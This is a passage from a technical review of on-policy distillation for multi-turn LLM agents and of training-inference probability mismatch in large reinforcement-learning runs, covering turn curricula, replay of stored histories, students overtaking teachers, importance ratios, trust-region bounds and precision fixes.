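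The most striking gain, from 0.3% to about 24%, depends on a collapse in ordinary distillation that other researchers did not see. In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used the same training software, a student of the same size and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, and ordinary distillation reached 23.6%. So thirty turns alone are not enough to make a small student collapse.

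Starting with early turns helped both Qwen3 students in Sun and colleagues' runs, but not their Qwen2.5 student. In *State-OPD* (2026), which used one seed, starting with early turns lowered average success across five test settings by 0.9 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 0.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter one.

Li, Zheng and colleagues let the teacher take some turns during training. The probability of a teacher turn fell from 1 to 0 over the first 80% of training. This raised Qwen3-1.7B's average success on three benchmarks from 16.1% to 19.9%. A constant share of teacher turns worked less well. Raising the share from 25% to 75% increased partial credit slightly but reduced the share of tasks completed from 16.1% to 14.8%, perhaps because the student got less practice at recovering from its own mistakes. The method transferred poorly to Sun and colleagues' Qwen2.5 pair,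 where success fell from 40.4% to 22.3%.

### The student's actions and its account of them

In the apple example, the history contains both a record of what happened and the student's false claim that the task is done. *State-OPD* separates the two in a handover test. The researchers stopped ALFWorld episodes by Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B at various turns, restored the environment by replaying the student's actions, and had Qwen3-32B finish the task. The teacher received either the full history or only the task, actions and observations:

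$$s_t = (g, o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

Removing the student's earlier reasoning helped at every depth. With the 4-billion-parameter student, it raised the teacher's success by 0.8 points at early turns and 20.3 points at late ones. Both versions started from the same situation at the same turn, so some of the teacher's weakness late in an episode came from the student's text rather than from the state of the house. But removing the reasoning also shortens the prompt, and separating the effect of content from that of length would require a comparison with irrelevant text of equal length.

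The earlier reasoning also affected the scores. The reverse KL fell with depth when the teacher read full histories, but rose when it scored the same responses without the earlier reasoning. With full histories, the teacher's predictions moved closer to the student's even as they became a worse guide to the task, much like those of the teachers that followed the student's text into loops.

This may explain why the KL rose with depth in *TCOD*. Its prompt template resembles the shortened history in *State-OPD* because it includes recent observations and actions but apparently not the earlier reasoning.

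The training method in *State-OPD* hides the student's earlier reasoning from the teacher and samples extra responses at turns where the student is uncertain. Average success rose from 26.1% to 31.7% for Qwen3-4B, but only from 18.9% to 20.8% for Qwen3-1.7B. The extra responses may account for part of these gains.

### Choosing turns and tokens

Sun and colleagues tested whether large disagreement between teacher and student, measured by KL divergence, identifies the turns where teaching helps most. They restored the environment at a chosen turn and let a frozen student continue for three turns, once with a one-sentence hint from the teacher and once without. They then compared the teacher's average log-probability for the two continuations. In 37% of 286 comparisons, the hint didn't help or made the result worse. The turn with the largest KL divergence also had the largest gain from the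 hint in only a third of episodes.

The LENS-OPD method therefore uses KL only to pick a candidate turn. If a hint at that turn improves the continuation, the student trains to give the hinted response without seeing the hint. The method also adjusts how fast the episode limit grows, based on how much probability the student gives to the teacher's preferred tokens at the last permitted turn.

Within an accepted turn, the software gives more weight to tokens where the student resists a choice that the teacher clearly prefers. Let $v_S$ and $v_T$ be the student's and the teacher's most likely tokens. Before rescaling, the weight is

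$$w = \min\left(5,\; 1 + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v_S)}{\pi_\theta(v_T)} \cdot \frac{\pi_T(v_T)}{\pi_T(v_T)+\pi_T(v_S)}\right).$$

Suppose the student assigns a probability of 0.8 to its own choice and 0.1 to the teacher's choice. If the teacher assigns those tokens 0.05 and 0.9, the weight is 2.97. If the teacher is nearly undecided, with 0.30 and 0.31, the weight is still 2.06, so the formula does little to filter out weak preferences.

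LENS-OPD raised ALFWorld success from 36.4% to 47.9% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 42.8% to 52.4% for Qwen3-4B. On ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, the Qwen3-1.7B student completed slightly more tasks but earned less partial credit, 35.8 points compared with 42.1.

Removing any one of the method's main parts lowered the smaller student's ALFWorld success rate to 39–41%, below the 42.6% it reached with the simple early-turns-first curriculum. It is hard to see why the remaining parts should do worse than that curriculum alone, so the gain may depend on how the parts interact.

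The test for useful hints measures the probability the teacher assigns to the continuation, not whether the agent completes the task. A continuation could score well just because it follows the teacher's own hint, and earlier experiments showed that teachers can assign high probability to useless repetition.

### Replaying stored histories

Running an agent through its environment for every update is slow. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces these runs with complete, stored teacher episodes. The student reads a stored history and writes one response, which the teacher scores. The environment never executes the response, so training needs no tool calls, and each rollout is at least four times as fast.

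They call it a "prefix trap" when histories that are more relevant to the student are less familiar to the teacher, and vice versa. Their method uses teacher histories and favors early turns, before the two models' histories have diverged much. It beat live distillation on mathematics with Python when the teacher was much stronger than the student, and roughly matched it on search tasks, where the teacher was already reliable on student histories.

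*Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested replay on much longer tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, agents must fix problems in real software repositories, and in BrowseComp-Plus they must search at length for an answer. The Qwen3.5 student has 9 billion parameters and its teacher has 27 billion. The last column is for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with a 30-billion-parameter teacher.

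| Training | SWE-bench Verified (Qwen3.5) | BrowseComp-Plus (Qwen3.5) | SWE-bench Verified (Qwen3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial student) | 53.2% | 42.5% | 10.8% |
| Live episodes, every turn | 56.3% | 47.2% | 18.7% |
| Live episodes, one random turn | 57.7% | 47.1% | 20.3% |
| Teacher histories, all turns equally likely | 53.7% | 45.9% | 17.1% |
| Teacher histories, early turns favored | 53.9% | 45.5% | 18.3% |
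| CARE-OPD, their method | 59.5% | 49.6% | 23.0% |

Training on one random turn from each live episode worked about as well as training on every turn, even though Qwen3.5 episodes on SWE-bench averaged 84.9 turns. The better explanation seems to be that what the model learns from different turns overlaps. Hou and colleagues suggest that unreliable scores late in an episode may limit the value of full episodes, but random selection includes late turns in the same proportion.

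Favoring early turns performed about as well as weighting all turns equally. In its best setting, that method gives each turn 0.9 times the weight of the one before, so the first 22 turns of a long episode receive about 90% of the weight. The late turns here followed the teacher's own actions, so this is some evidence that late position alone does little harm when the preceding history is sound. The evidence is weak for Qwen3.5 on SWE-bench, because neither method improved the student by even one point.

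In 10% of the episodes that CARE-OPD stores, a frozen copy of the initial student acts for a random number of turns before the teacher takes over. The method keeps only episodes that end in success, and the current student practices only on turns after that handover. The student learns how to continue after mistakes like its own without training on those mistakes.

The teacher was less certain just after taking over. Its average top-token probability was below 90% for 35.1% of responses in the first three turns after the switch, compared with 26.2% across all turns after the switch. Its confidence then recovered even though the episode kept getting longer, which suggests that a sound continuation can partly undo the effect of an unfamiliar history. However, the method discards failed episodes, so this sample excludes those in which the teacher never recovered.

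Training with histories that the student started raised success on SWE-bench from 53.7% to 55.1%. Also discarding the 10% of responses on which the teacher was least confident raised success to 57.1%.

The method's other component uses the teacher as a judge. After an episode, the teacher reads the whole record and selects the 40% of turns containing a diagnosis, correction or check that later events supported. Used alone on teacher histories, this selection raised success from 53.7% to 57.3%, while selecting a random 40% made no difference. The judge often chose turns far into the episode, so late turns can be worth learning from, although turn number is a poor guide to which ones are.

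### Gains beyond the teacher that later disappear

A student can also lose skills when something it does well differs from what the teacher would do. In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small students on ALFWorld, and both overtook their much larger teachers before their performance dropped.

| Student and teacher | Student before training | Teacher | Student's peak | Student at the end |
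|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B and 27B | 11.6% | 80.0% | 86.1% | 80.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B and 31B | 16.5% | 68.9% | 82.8% | 73.7% |

Choosing a peak from test results somewhat exaggerates the later fall. For Gemma, a stopping rule that used only success during training also led to 82.8%, so that peak was probably not just a lucky test result. For Qwen, the same rule led to only 79.8%, so it doesn't support that peak in the same way.

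Zhong and colleagues explain the pattern with a task that requires two correct decisions. The student makes them correctly with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the teacher with $q_1$ and $q_2$, so their success rates are $p_1p_2$ and $q_1q_2$. With forward KL, which they used in their main runs, the gradient for the logit $z_i$ behind decision $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial z_i} = p_i - q_i.$$

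Training therefore raises the student's probability of an action when it is below the teacher's and lowers it when it is above, whether or not the action works. Suppose a task requires two correct decisions. The student starts with a 0.99 probability of getting the first right and 0.10 for the second, while the teacher has 0.83 for both. The student's success rate is 9.9% and the teacher's is 68.9%. If the student's second probability rises to 0.83 before the first falls, its success rate reaches about 82%. Further training then lowers the first probability to 0.83, and the success rate drops to 68.9%, even though the loss falls throughout.

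The apple task shows both changes in a real run. By update 15, the student's probability of going to the microwave had risen from less than 0.0001 to 0.87. Its probability of then heating the apple had fallen from 0.82 to 0.58, because the teacher gave this correct action a probability of only 0.076. The student could now complete the task, but training on the teacher's probabilities was still making it less likely to take this necessary step.

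Across successful Qwen episodes near the peak, the average probability of actions that the teacher strongly disfavored fell from 0.36 to 0.12 within five updates. The average for actions that the teacher supported rose from 0.80 to 0.89.

Success fell mainly on tasks where the teacher was weak. Between the peak and the end of training, it dropped by 27.4 points for Qwen and 22.1 for Gemma on tasks the teacher never solved, but stayed near the peak on tasks the teacher always solved. This suggests that the decline came from the teacher being weak on those tasks from the start. The two-decision example shows the same rise and fall without any drift or accumulated error.

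Depth could still contribute, because tasks that the teacher never solves may take longer, and the student's history may itself make the teacher reject a correct action. Researchers could test the effect of this history by bringing the teacher to the same state through its own actions and checking whether it then gives the correct action a higher probability.

Zhong and colleagues' remedy is further evidence that the teacher's disagreement causes the losses. In successful episodes, they stopped training the student toward the teacher on actions that the teacher gave a lower probability than the student did. This change, which ignores turn number, raised final success from 80.7% to 87.8% for Qwen and from 73.7% to 87.0% for Gemma. Adding a penalty when the probability of such an action fell below 0.5 raised success to 91.0% and 88.9%. However, the remedy uses information about whether each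 episode succeeded, which ordinary distillation lacks.

### How long the episodes are

Most of these experiments use short episodes. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld runs typically stop after 30 turns, and WebShop runs after 15. *TCOD* limits each training response to 512 tokens, so a 30-turn episode contains at most 15,360 tokens of the student's text, which is no more than some single mathematics answers in earlier experiments.

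The software and research tasks are longer. Hou and colleagues allow 150 turns and 128,000 tokens of context, and *Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents with the same amount of context and more than 75 tool-use turns. But an episode with many turns can still be quick. Hou and colleagues' synchronous live training completed 60 updates in 7.5 hours. Each update waited for the slowest episode in its batch, so even the slowest episodes averaged less than eight minutes. These episodes are far shorter than those of agents that work for hours, although machine time is not the same as the time a skilled person would need.

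An agent that works for hours may fill its context window and have to continue from a summary of its earlier work. None of these experiments tests a teacher's scores after such a summary. The handover results in *State-OPD* give some reason for concern, because a summary written by the student could repeat the student's misreadings and omit the observations that would correct them. The experiments also provide little evidence about mistakes whose effects appear only hours later, since the longest episodes involve repositories and search tools where most actions are easy to reverse.

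## Large reinforcement-learning runs: when two programs disagree about probabilities

Reinforcement learning can become unstable even when a checker grades every answer accurately. Large training systems load the same model into two programs. An inference engine, such as vLLM, generates the rollouts, and a training engine computes the gradients and updates the weights. The standard update assumes that both programs give each token the same probability, but they rarely do. This difference, called the training-inference mismatch, affects any method that trains a model on its own fresh rollouts, including on-policy distillation.

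### Why the probabilities differ

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the disagreement mainly to rounding. Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. When a program rounds after every addition, the result depends on the order of the additions. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit format that cannot represent 2.5, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2.

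The two programs add numbers in different orders because the inference engine generates one token at a time, while the training engine processes all tokens of a rollout in parallel. They also use different kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication. Even the same kernel may add numbers in a different order depending on how many rollouts it handles at once.

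The two programs assign nearly the same probability to most tokens, but they differ a lot on a few. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares them on a sentence that Qwen3-8B wrote. After "The problem states", the inference engine continued with "that", while the training engine's most likely token was a colon followed by line breaks. In a training run with Qwen3-1.7B, the average difference in log-probability was small, but the largest differences were close to 1, which means the two probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7.

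Mixture-of-experts models are more prone to large differences between the two programs' probabilities. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal router scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks, so different weights process the token. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the differences stayed close to zero in a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small share of the differences was very large, and this share grew with the number of layers in which the two programs chose different experts.

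Stale weights add a second gap. To keep the GPUs busy, many systems let the inference engine continue with old weights while the training engine moves on. Marek and Ryabinin point out that some coding episodes last hours or days, so parts of one rollout can come from different versions of the model. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) separate the two gaps by having the training engine also compute each probability with the old weights:

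$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the inference engine's probability, $\pi_\theta$ is the training engine's probability with the current weights, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the training engine's probability with the weights that generated the rollout. All three probabilities are conditional on the same prefix. The first term on the right is the policy lag and the second is the numerical discrepancy. Both distort the update, but only the second is a mismatch between engines using the same weights.

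### From single tokens to whole rollouts

An exact correction would multiply each rollout's update by its importance ratio, the probability of the rollout under the training engine divided by its probability under the inference engine. The ratio for a whole rollout is the product of its token ratios:

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} = \exp\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t\right),$$

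where $d_t$ is the difference between the two log-probabilities of token $t$.

If these differences are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 1% per token, their sum over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of $0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$. A difference of one standard deviation then changes the rollout's ratio by a factor of 2.7. If the standard deviation per token is 0.05, the sum's standard deviation is 5, and the factor is about 148.

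The effect on training is even larger than these factors suggest, because a few rollouts with enormous ratios can take almost all the weight in a batch, as with the raw prefix weights in distillation. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the share of a batch that still counts after weighting. It equals 1 divided by the average squared ratio. If the sum follows a normal distribution, the effective sample size is 37% when the sum's standard deviation is 1, and about one part in 70 billion when it is 5.

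Correlated errors can make the ratio much more extreme. If every pair of token errors had a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the sum in the first example would rise from 1 to about 10. If all the errors were equal, it would be 100. Some correlation seems plausible, because later tokens reuse the inference engine's stored results for earlier ones, including any rounding errors in them.

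A constant offset adds up in the same way. Li, Zhou and Lan used an inference engine with 8-bit numbers and measured a log-probability discrepancy of about 0.02 per token. On long answers this added up to 8.9, which is a probability ratio of about 7,300. But after a correction at each token, the remaining bias in the update was no larger than ordinary gradient noise. A large ratio over a whole answer is therefore not harmful in itself, provided the software doesn't multiply the update by it.

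Most systems use token ratios for this reason. A token ratio corrects the probability of choosing the next token after a given prefix, but not the probability of reaching that prefix. This introduces some bias but greatly reduces noise, as does the token-level estimator in distillation.

### A small bias that repeats at every step

Mismatch can also compound from one training step to the next, even when rollouts are short. In plain reinforcement learning, the update for a token is its reward $R$ times $s$, the direction that makes the token more likely. Marek and Ryabinin split the average update at a prefix into two parts:

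$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\,s] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[s] + \operatorname{Cov}_\mu(R,s).$$

The covariance reflects which tokens lead to higher rewards. They call the other term drift, and it is zero when the two programs agree.

Suppose the training engine gives two tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, the inference engine gives them 0.61 and 0.39, and every answer earns a reward of 1. Neither token is better, so the model should learn nothing. But for the first token's logit, the average of $s$ is $0.61 \times 0.4 - 0.39 \times 0.6 = 0.01$, so the update makes the first token slightly more likely. If the inference engine still gives that token slightly more probability than the training engine does after receiving the new weights, the next update makes it more likely again.

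GRPO and similar methods calculate a rollout's advantage by subtracting the average reward of all rollouts for the same prompt from its own reward. This reduces drift but does not remove it, because a prefix that is heading for a right answer still has a positive expected advantage, and one that contains a mistake usually has a negative one.

To test whether drift causes collapse, Marek and Ryabinin added a fixed random offset to the inference engine's weights and trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Larger offsets led to earlier collapse. With token ratios capped at a fixed value, training was stable under the smallest offset but collapsed at about step 180 under the middle one and step 40 under the largest. Their correction, score centering, subtracts the average of $s$ at each prefix and needs no ratios. Only runs with score centering survived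 the largest offset. All the runs used short outputs, so mismatch can cause collapse even without long rollouts.

Stale weights create a stronger feedback loop because each update to the model widens the gap. Li, Zhou and Lan trained the same model for 40 steps with either an 8-bit inference engine or one that kept the initial weights throughout. Training with neither problem raised accuracy from 8.2% to 46.5%.

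| Correction | 8-bit inference engine | Stale weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped token ratios | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering fully repaired the numerical problem, but no correction compensated for the stale weights. Capping the ratios works less well as the policy lag grows. In a run with Qwen3-1.7B, the model began to diverge from normally trained ones at step 11, the same step at which the effective sample size of the token ratios fell below one half. Li, Zhou and Lan therefore propose updating the inference engine's weights whenever the effective sample size falls below one half. In their 1.7B runs, this prevented collapses that token-level corrections alone did not.

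### Why the error bound grows with the square of length

Theory offers another way to ask how much mismatch a long rollout can tolerate. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare the true change in expected reward with the approximation that training maximizes. With $\rho_t$ for the token ratio and a reward between 0 and 1, these are

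$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[R\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t-1\right)\right], \qquad L=\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[R\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\right].$$

The sum approximates the product well only while the combined change is small. If every ratio is 1.01, then for a 10-token rollout the product minus 1 is 0.105 and the sum is 0.100. For a 1,000-token rollout, the product minus 1 is about 21,000 and the sum is 10.

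To bound the average error, let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total variation distance between the two policies at any prefix, meaning the share of probability that would have to move to turn one next-token distribution into the other. At any position, the new policy's choice of token can change the expected reward by at most $2\varepsilon$. But the approximation measures this change on prefixes that the old policy wrote. After $t-1$ tokens, the distributions of the old and new prefixes can differ by up to $(t-1)\varepsilon$, because each earlier token can add $\varepsilon$. This allows an error of $4\varepsilon^2(t-1)$ at position $t$, and summing over positions gives

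$$|\text{error}| \le 2T(T-1)\,\varepsilon^2.$$

The bound grows roughly with the square of the output length, as does the imitation-learning bound for a copied policy. If the KL divergence at each token is at most $\delta = 0.0001$, then $\varepsilon$ is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. For 4,096 tokens, this gives a bound of 1,677, which is useless when the reward cannot exceed 1.

The first improvement uses the fact that KL divergences add up over tokens, while total variation grows only with the square root of KL. The old and new prefix distributions then differ by at most $\sqrt{(t-1)\delta/2}$, and the error bound becomes

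$$|\text{error}| \le \tfrac{4}{3}\,T^{3/2}\,\delta,$$

or about 35 in the example. A further version replaces the growing difference between prefixes with a single limit based on $D$, the KL divergence over the whole rollout:

$$|\text{error}| \le 2T\sqrt{\delta D}.$$

With $D = 0.01$, this gives 8.2. Li, Liu and colleagues get 4.1 by also assuming values for the total variation distances. The bound grows linearly only if $D$ stays the same as rollouts get longer. If every token contributed its full $\delta$, $D$ would equal $T\delta$ and the bound would again grow with $T^{3/2}$.

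The bound of 4.1 is more than four times the largest possible reward, although they describe their guarantee as non-vacuous. The bound would have to be about 400 times smaller to guarantee that an update with a predicted gain of one percentage point improves the model at all.

### Clipping tokens and discarding rollouts

Li, Liu and colleagues stress that their bounds depend on the worst token, which the usual safeguard, clipping, does not control. PPO, the algorithm on which GRPO is based, clips token ratios so that a token stops affecting the update once its ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update. However, clipping does not limit the penalty on a token from a failed rollout if its ratio is already high. If the training engine gives such a token a probability of 0.9 and the inference engine gave it 0.001, the ratio is 900 and the penalty is multiplied by 900. A large penalty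 would make sense if the model had learned to prefer a bad token, but here the difference could come from a change of experts.

If the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.9 and the training engine gives it 0.001, the ratio of training to inference probability is close to zero, and the token does little damage. But every later token follows one that the training engine would almost never have sampled. Clipping or dropping that one token doesn't fix this, because it changes the loss but leaves the two policies just as far apart.

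The worst token may matter less in theory than Li, Liu and colleagues suggest. They prove that the average divergence can be small even when the divergence at some prefix is large, but the prefix in their proof is almost never reached, so it would have almost no effect on the average reward either. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the same error that uses the average total variation distance, summed over the rollout, instead of a worst case, though this bound can be much looser.

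Li, Liu and colleagues propose trust region masking, which discards a whole rollout if the KL divergence at any token exceeds a threshold. If each token has an independent probability $p$ of exceeding it, a rollout of $T$ tokens is kept with probability $(1-p)^T$. With $p = 0.0001$, 90% of rollouts are kept at 1,000 tokens, 37% at 10,000 and 2% at Qwen3's limit of 38,912. The model would then train mostly on short answers. A threshold on the average divergence avoids this bias, but a long rollout can pass despite one extreme token.

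The formal guarantee requires that no prefix the model could reach exceeds the threshold, in which case masking discards nothing. When masking does discard rollouts, a weaker guarantee subtracts the discarded share from the predicted gain. Discarding 10% of rollouts therefore lowers the predicted gain by 0.1, which is probably more than a single update could achieve.

Masking still helped in practice. Training Qwen3-8B-Base was stable with a limit of 0.05 on the largest divergence in a rollout, or with a limit of 0.001 on the average. Looser limits of 0.1 and 0.002 failed when used alone but worked when combined. The limit of 0.05 is 500 times the $\delta$ in the numerical example, so the bounds do not explain this success. Masking more likely helps because it removes the few rollouts that would cause the most damaging updates.

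### Does mismatch cause collapse or accompany it?

Mismatch often grows as training becomes unstable, but it is hard to tell from such runs which causes the other. A deteriorating model may write more improbable tokens, and Qi, Zhou and colleagues found that the ratio between the two programs' probabilities varies most for those tokens. Mismatch could therefore be a symptom of a collapse that started for another reason.

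*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* provides the clearest test. It introduces VeXact, an inference engine that uses the training engine's model code and always adds numbers in the same order, so the two programs compute bit-for-bit identical probabilities. The paper compares VeXact with vLLM under the same training settings.

The first experiments used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch and does no clipping. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and rollouts of up to 20,480 tokens, the vLLM run improved until about step 280 and then declined. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. A smaller dense model also trained much more stably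 with VeXact.

GRPO makes several updates per batch and needs the old probability of each token as a reference. The training engine can recompute this probability, or the software can use the one the inference engine recorded. For Qwen3-1.7B, the training reward declined with either choice but stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With recomputed probabilities, it fell to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. With recorded probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 but did not collapse completely. VeXact was also more stable with two other random seeds, another set of problems and a Llama model.

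Recomputation goes wrong because it treats the rollouts as if the training engine had generated them. The recorded probabilities are the right reference, but the gradient is still computed from the training engine's probabilities, so an apparent improvement in the training engine may not carry over to the inference engine. In a check of the first ten steps on grade-school problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction under vLLM and none did under VeXact. The VeXact result is surprising because Zhang, Liao and colleagues found in their distillation experiments that updates at different positions often interfere with each other even without mismatch.

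These comparisons are strong evidence that mismatch can cause collapse, at least in mathematics training. They also show that a common warning signal, the estimated KL divergence between the old and new policies, can fail. With recomputed probabilities, it stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

Mismatch does not always lead to collapse. When Marek and Ryabinin trained a 30-billion-parameter model with an 8-bit inference engine, training remained stable for 800 steps without correction. When they also stored the inference engine's intermediate results in 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps. They suspect that milder mismatch does the same damage over a longer run, which would explain why developers disagree about how serious it is.

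Qi, Zhou and colleagues narrowed down which updates make training collapse. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. An unstable run became stable when they blocked an update only if the rollout had failed and the token's probability had fallen by more than 0.5 since the inference engine generated it. At most 0.5% of updates met both conditions. Blocking only drops of more than 0.8 did not prevent collapse, and neither did measuring the drop from recomputed probabilities instead of the engine's. Mismatch may therefore start the instability, while a small number of severe penalties turn it into a collapse.

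None of these experiments varied rollout length on its own. Longer rollouts contain more tokens that could trigger a severe penalty, but how much this matters in practice is unknown.

### Removing the mismatch or correcting for it

Exact agreement slows the run because kernels that add numbers in a fixed order take longer. Using FP16, an older 16-bit format, reduces the mismatch with less slowdown. FP16 stores numbers near 1 with eight times the precision of BF16 but covers a much narrower range. Very small gradients would round to zero, so the software multiplies the loss by a large factor and divides the gradients by it afterwards. Qi, Liu and colleagues report that FP16 made training more stable with several algorithms and model families.

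Greater precision did not make the model itself better. The same 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in a 32-bit format. Greater precision must therefore help training through closer agreement between the two programs or more accurate gradients.

FP16 also reduces a problem that importance ratios don't fix. The ratios help optimize the model as the training engine runs it, but users receive text from an inference engine. *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) argues that training should therefore aim to improve the model's performance on the inference engine.

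For mixture-of-experts models, developers can replay the expert routing. The inference engine records which experts it used for each token, and the training engine then uses the same ones. This prevents the largest jumps in probability, but developers have to store the routing choices, and ordinary rounding differences remain.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues instead change how PPO limits updates. PPO blocks a change in a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 because the ratio is 100, although only about 1% of the total probability moves. It may allow a drop from 0.99 to 0.80 because the ratio is 0.81, although 19% moves. Their DPPO method blocks an update when the divergence is too large and the update would increase it further. The simplest version measures only the change in the sampled token's probability. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, DPPO without replayed routing did better than the older methods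 with it, and adding replay improved DPPO further. But in Marek and Ryabinin's tests with offset weights, DPPO collapsed at about steps 160, 80 and 20 as the offset grew, so it does not protect against every persistent bias.

GSPO, a method from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses one ratio for the whole rollout. It takes the $T$-th root of the product of token ratios, which amounts to averaging the log-ratios instead of adding them. If the sum over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 5, the average has a standard deviation of 0.0005. This prevents the explosion but hides single bad tokens, because a token with a ratio of 900 changes the average by only 0.0007.

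Yu and colleagues improve on a fixed cap for token ratios. They start from an exact formula for the ratio $k$ between the training engine's probability $p$ and the inference engine's:

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token. Suppose the training engine's odds are three times as high. If $p = 0.1$, the ratio is 2.8, but if $p = 0.99$, it is only 1.02. A fixed cap of 2 would truncate the first token and not the second, although the programs disagree equally about both. Yu and colleagues found that $\eta$ varies little with the model's confidence, so they limit $\eta$ itself. This is equivalent to replacing $k$ with

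$$\min\{k,\; 1+\lambda(1-p)\},$$

with $\lambda = 2.3$ in the main runs. Their method, calibrated importance sampling, leaves ratios below 1 alone, because tokens with ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance. When they also raised the small ratios, average accuracy on the smallest model fell from 34.8% to 6.0%.

They trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school problems to compare the remedies. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests over three seeds.

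| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Fixed cap on token ratios | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| GSPO | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% |
| IcePop (drops tokens with extreme ratios) | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

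Calibrated importance sampling did best on all three models, but its lead over IcePop was less than one point each time, about the size of the variation between seeds. FP16 hardly helped, contrary to the results of Qi, Liu and colleagues. One reason may be that higher precision does not guarantee that both programs choose the same experts. Uncorrected training did not collapse here either, so the comparison tests accuracy under fairly mild conditions and provides little evidence about long rollouts.

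The evidence on fixed caps conflicts. They made training collapse sooner in Qi, Zhou and colleagues' experiments but were among the better methods in Marek and Ryabinin's. In the VeXact experiments, capping token ratios and also rejecting rollouts with too much total mismatch came closest to the exact reference. Qi, Zhou and colleagues suspect that caps hurt by weakening the updates for improbable tokens. Yu and colleagues' measurements support this, since a fixed cap removed most weight from those tokens.

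### What developers use

Developers of large models tend to combine several of these measures. IcePop works on the same principle as the token filters in MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5. Yu and colleagues trace IcePop to the Ling team's work on a trillion-parameter reasoning model. In a later report, that team applies a threshold to divergence instead of the ratio.

Others work on the software itself. DeepSeek-V4's developers wrote faster kernels whose results do not depend on the batch, according to the VeXact researchers. The Chinese company MiniMax computed the last layer of its M1 model in 32-bit precision, but Qi, Liu and colleagues cite later tests in which this did not prevent collapse.

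Reports still differ on whether training is stable. Marek and Ryabinin cite one team that found 8-bit rollouts stable with token ratios as the only correction. They also cite Microsoft's report on its MAI-Thinking-1 model, whose runs diverged even though the developers generated rollouts in BF16 and tried to minimize the mismatch.
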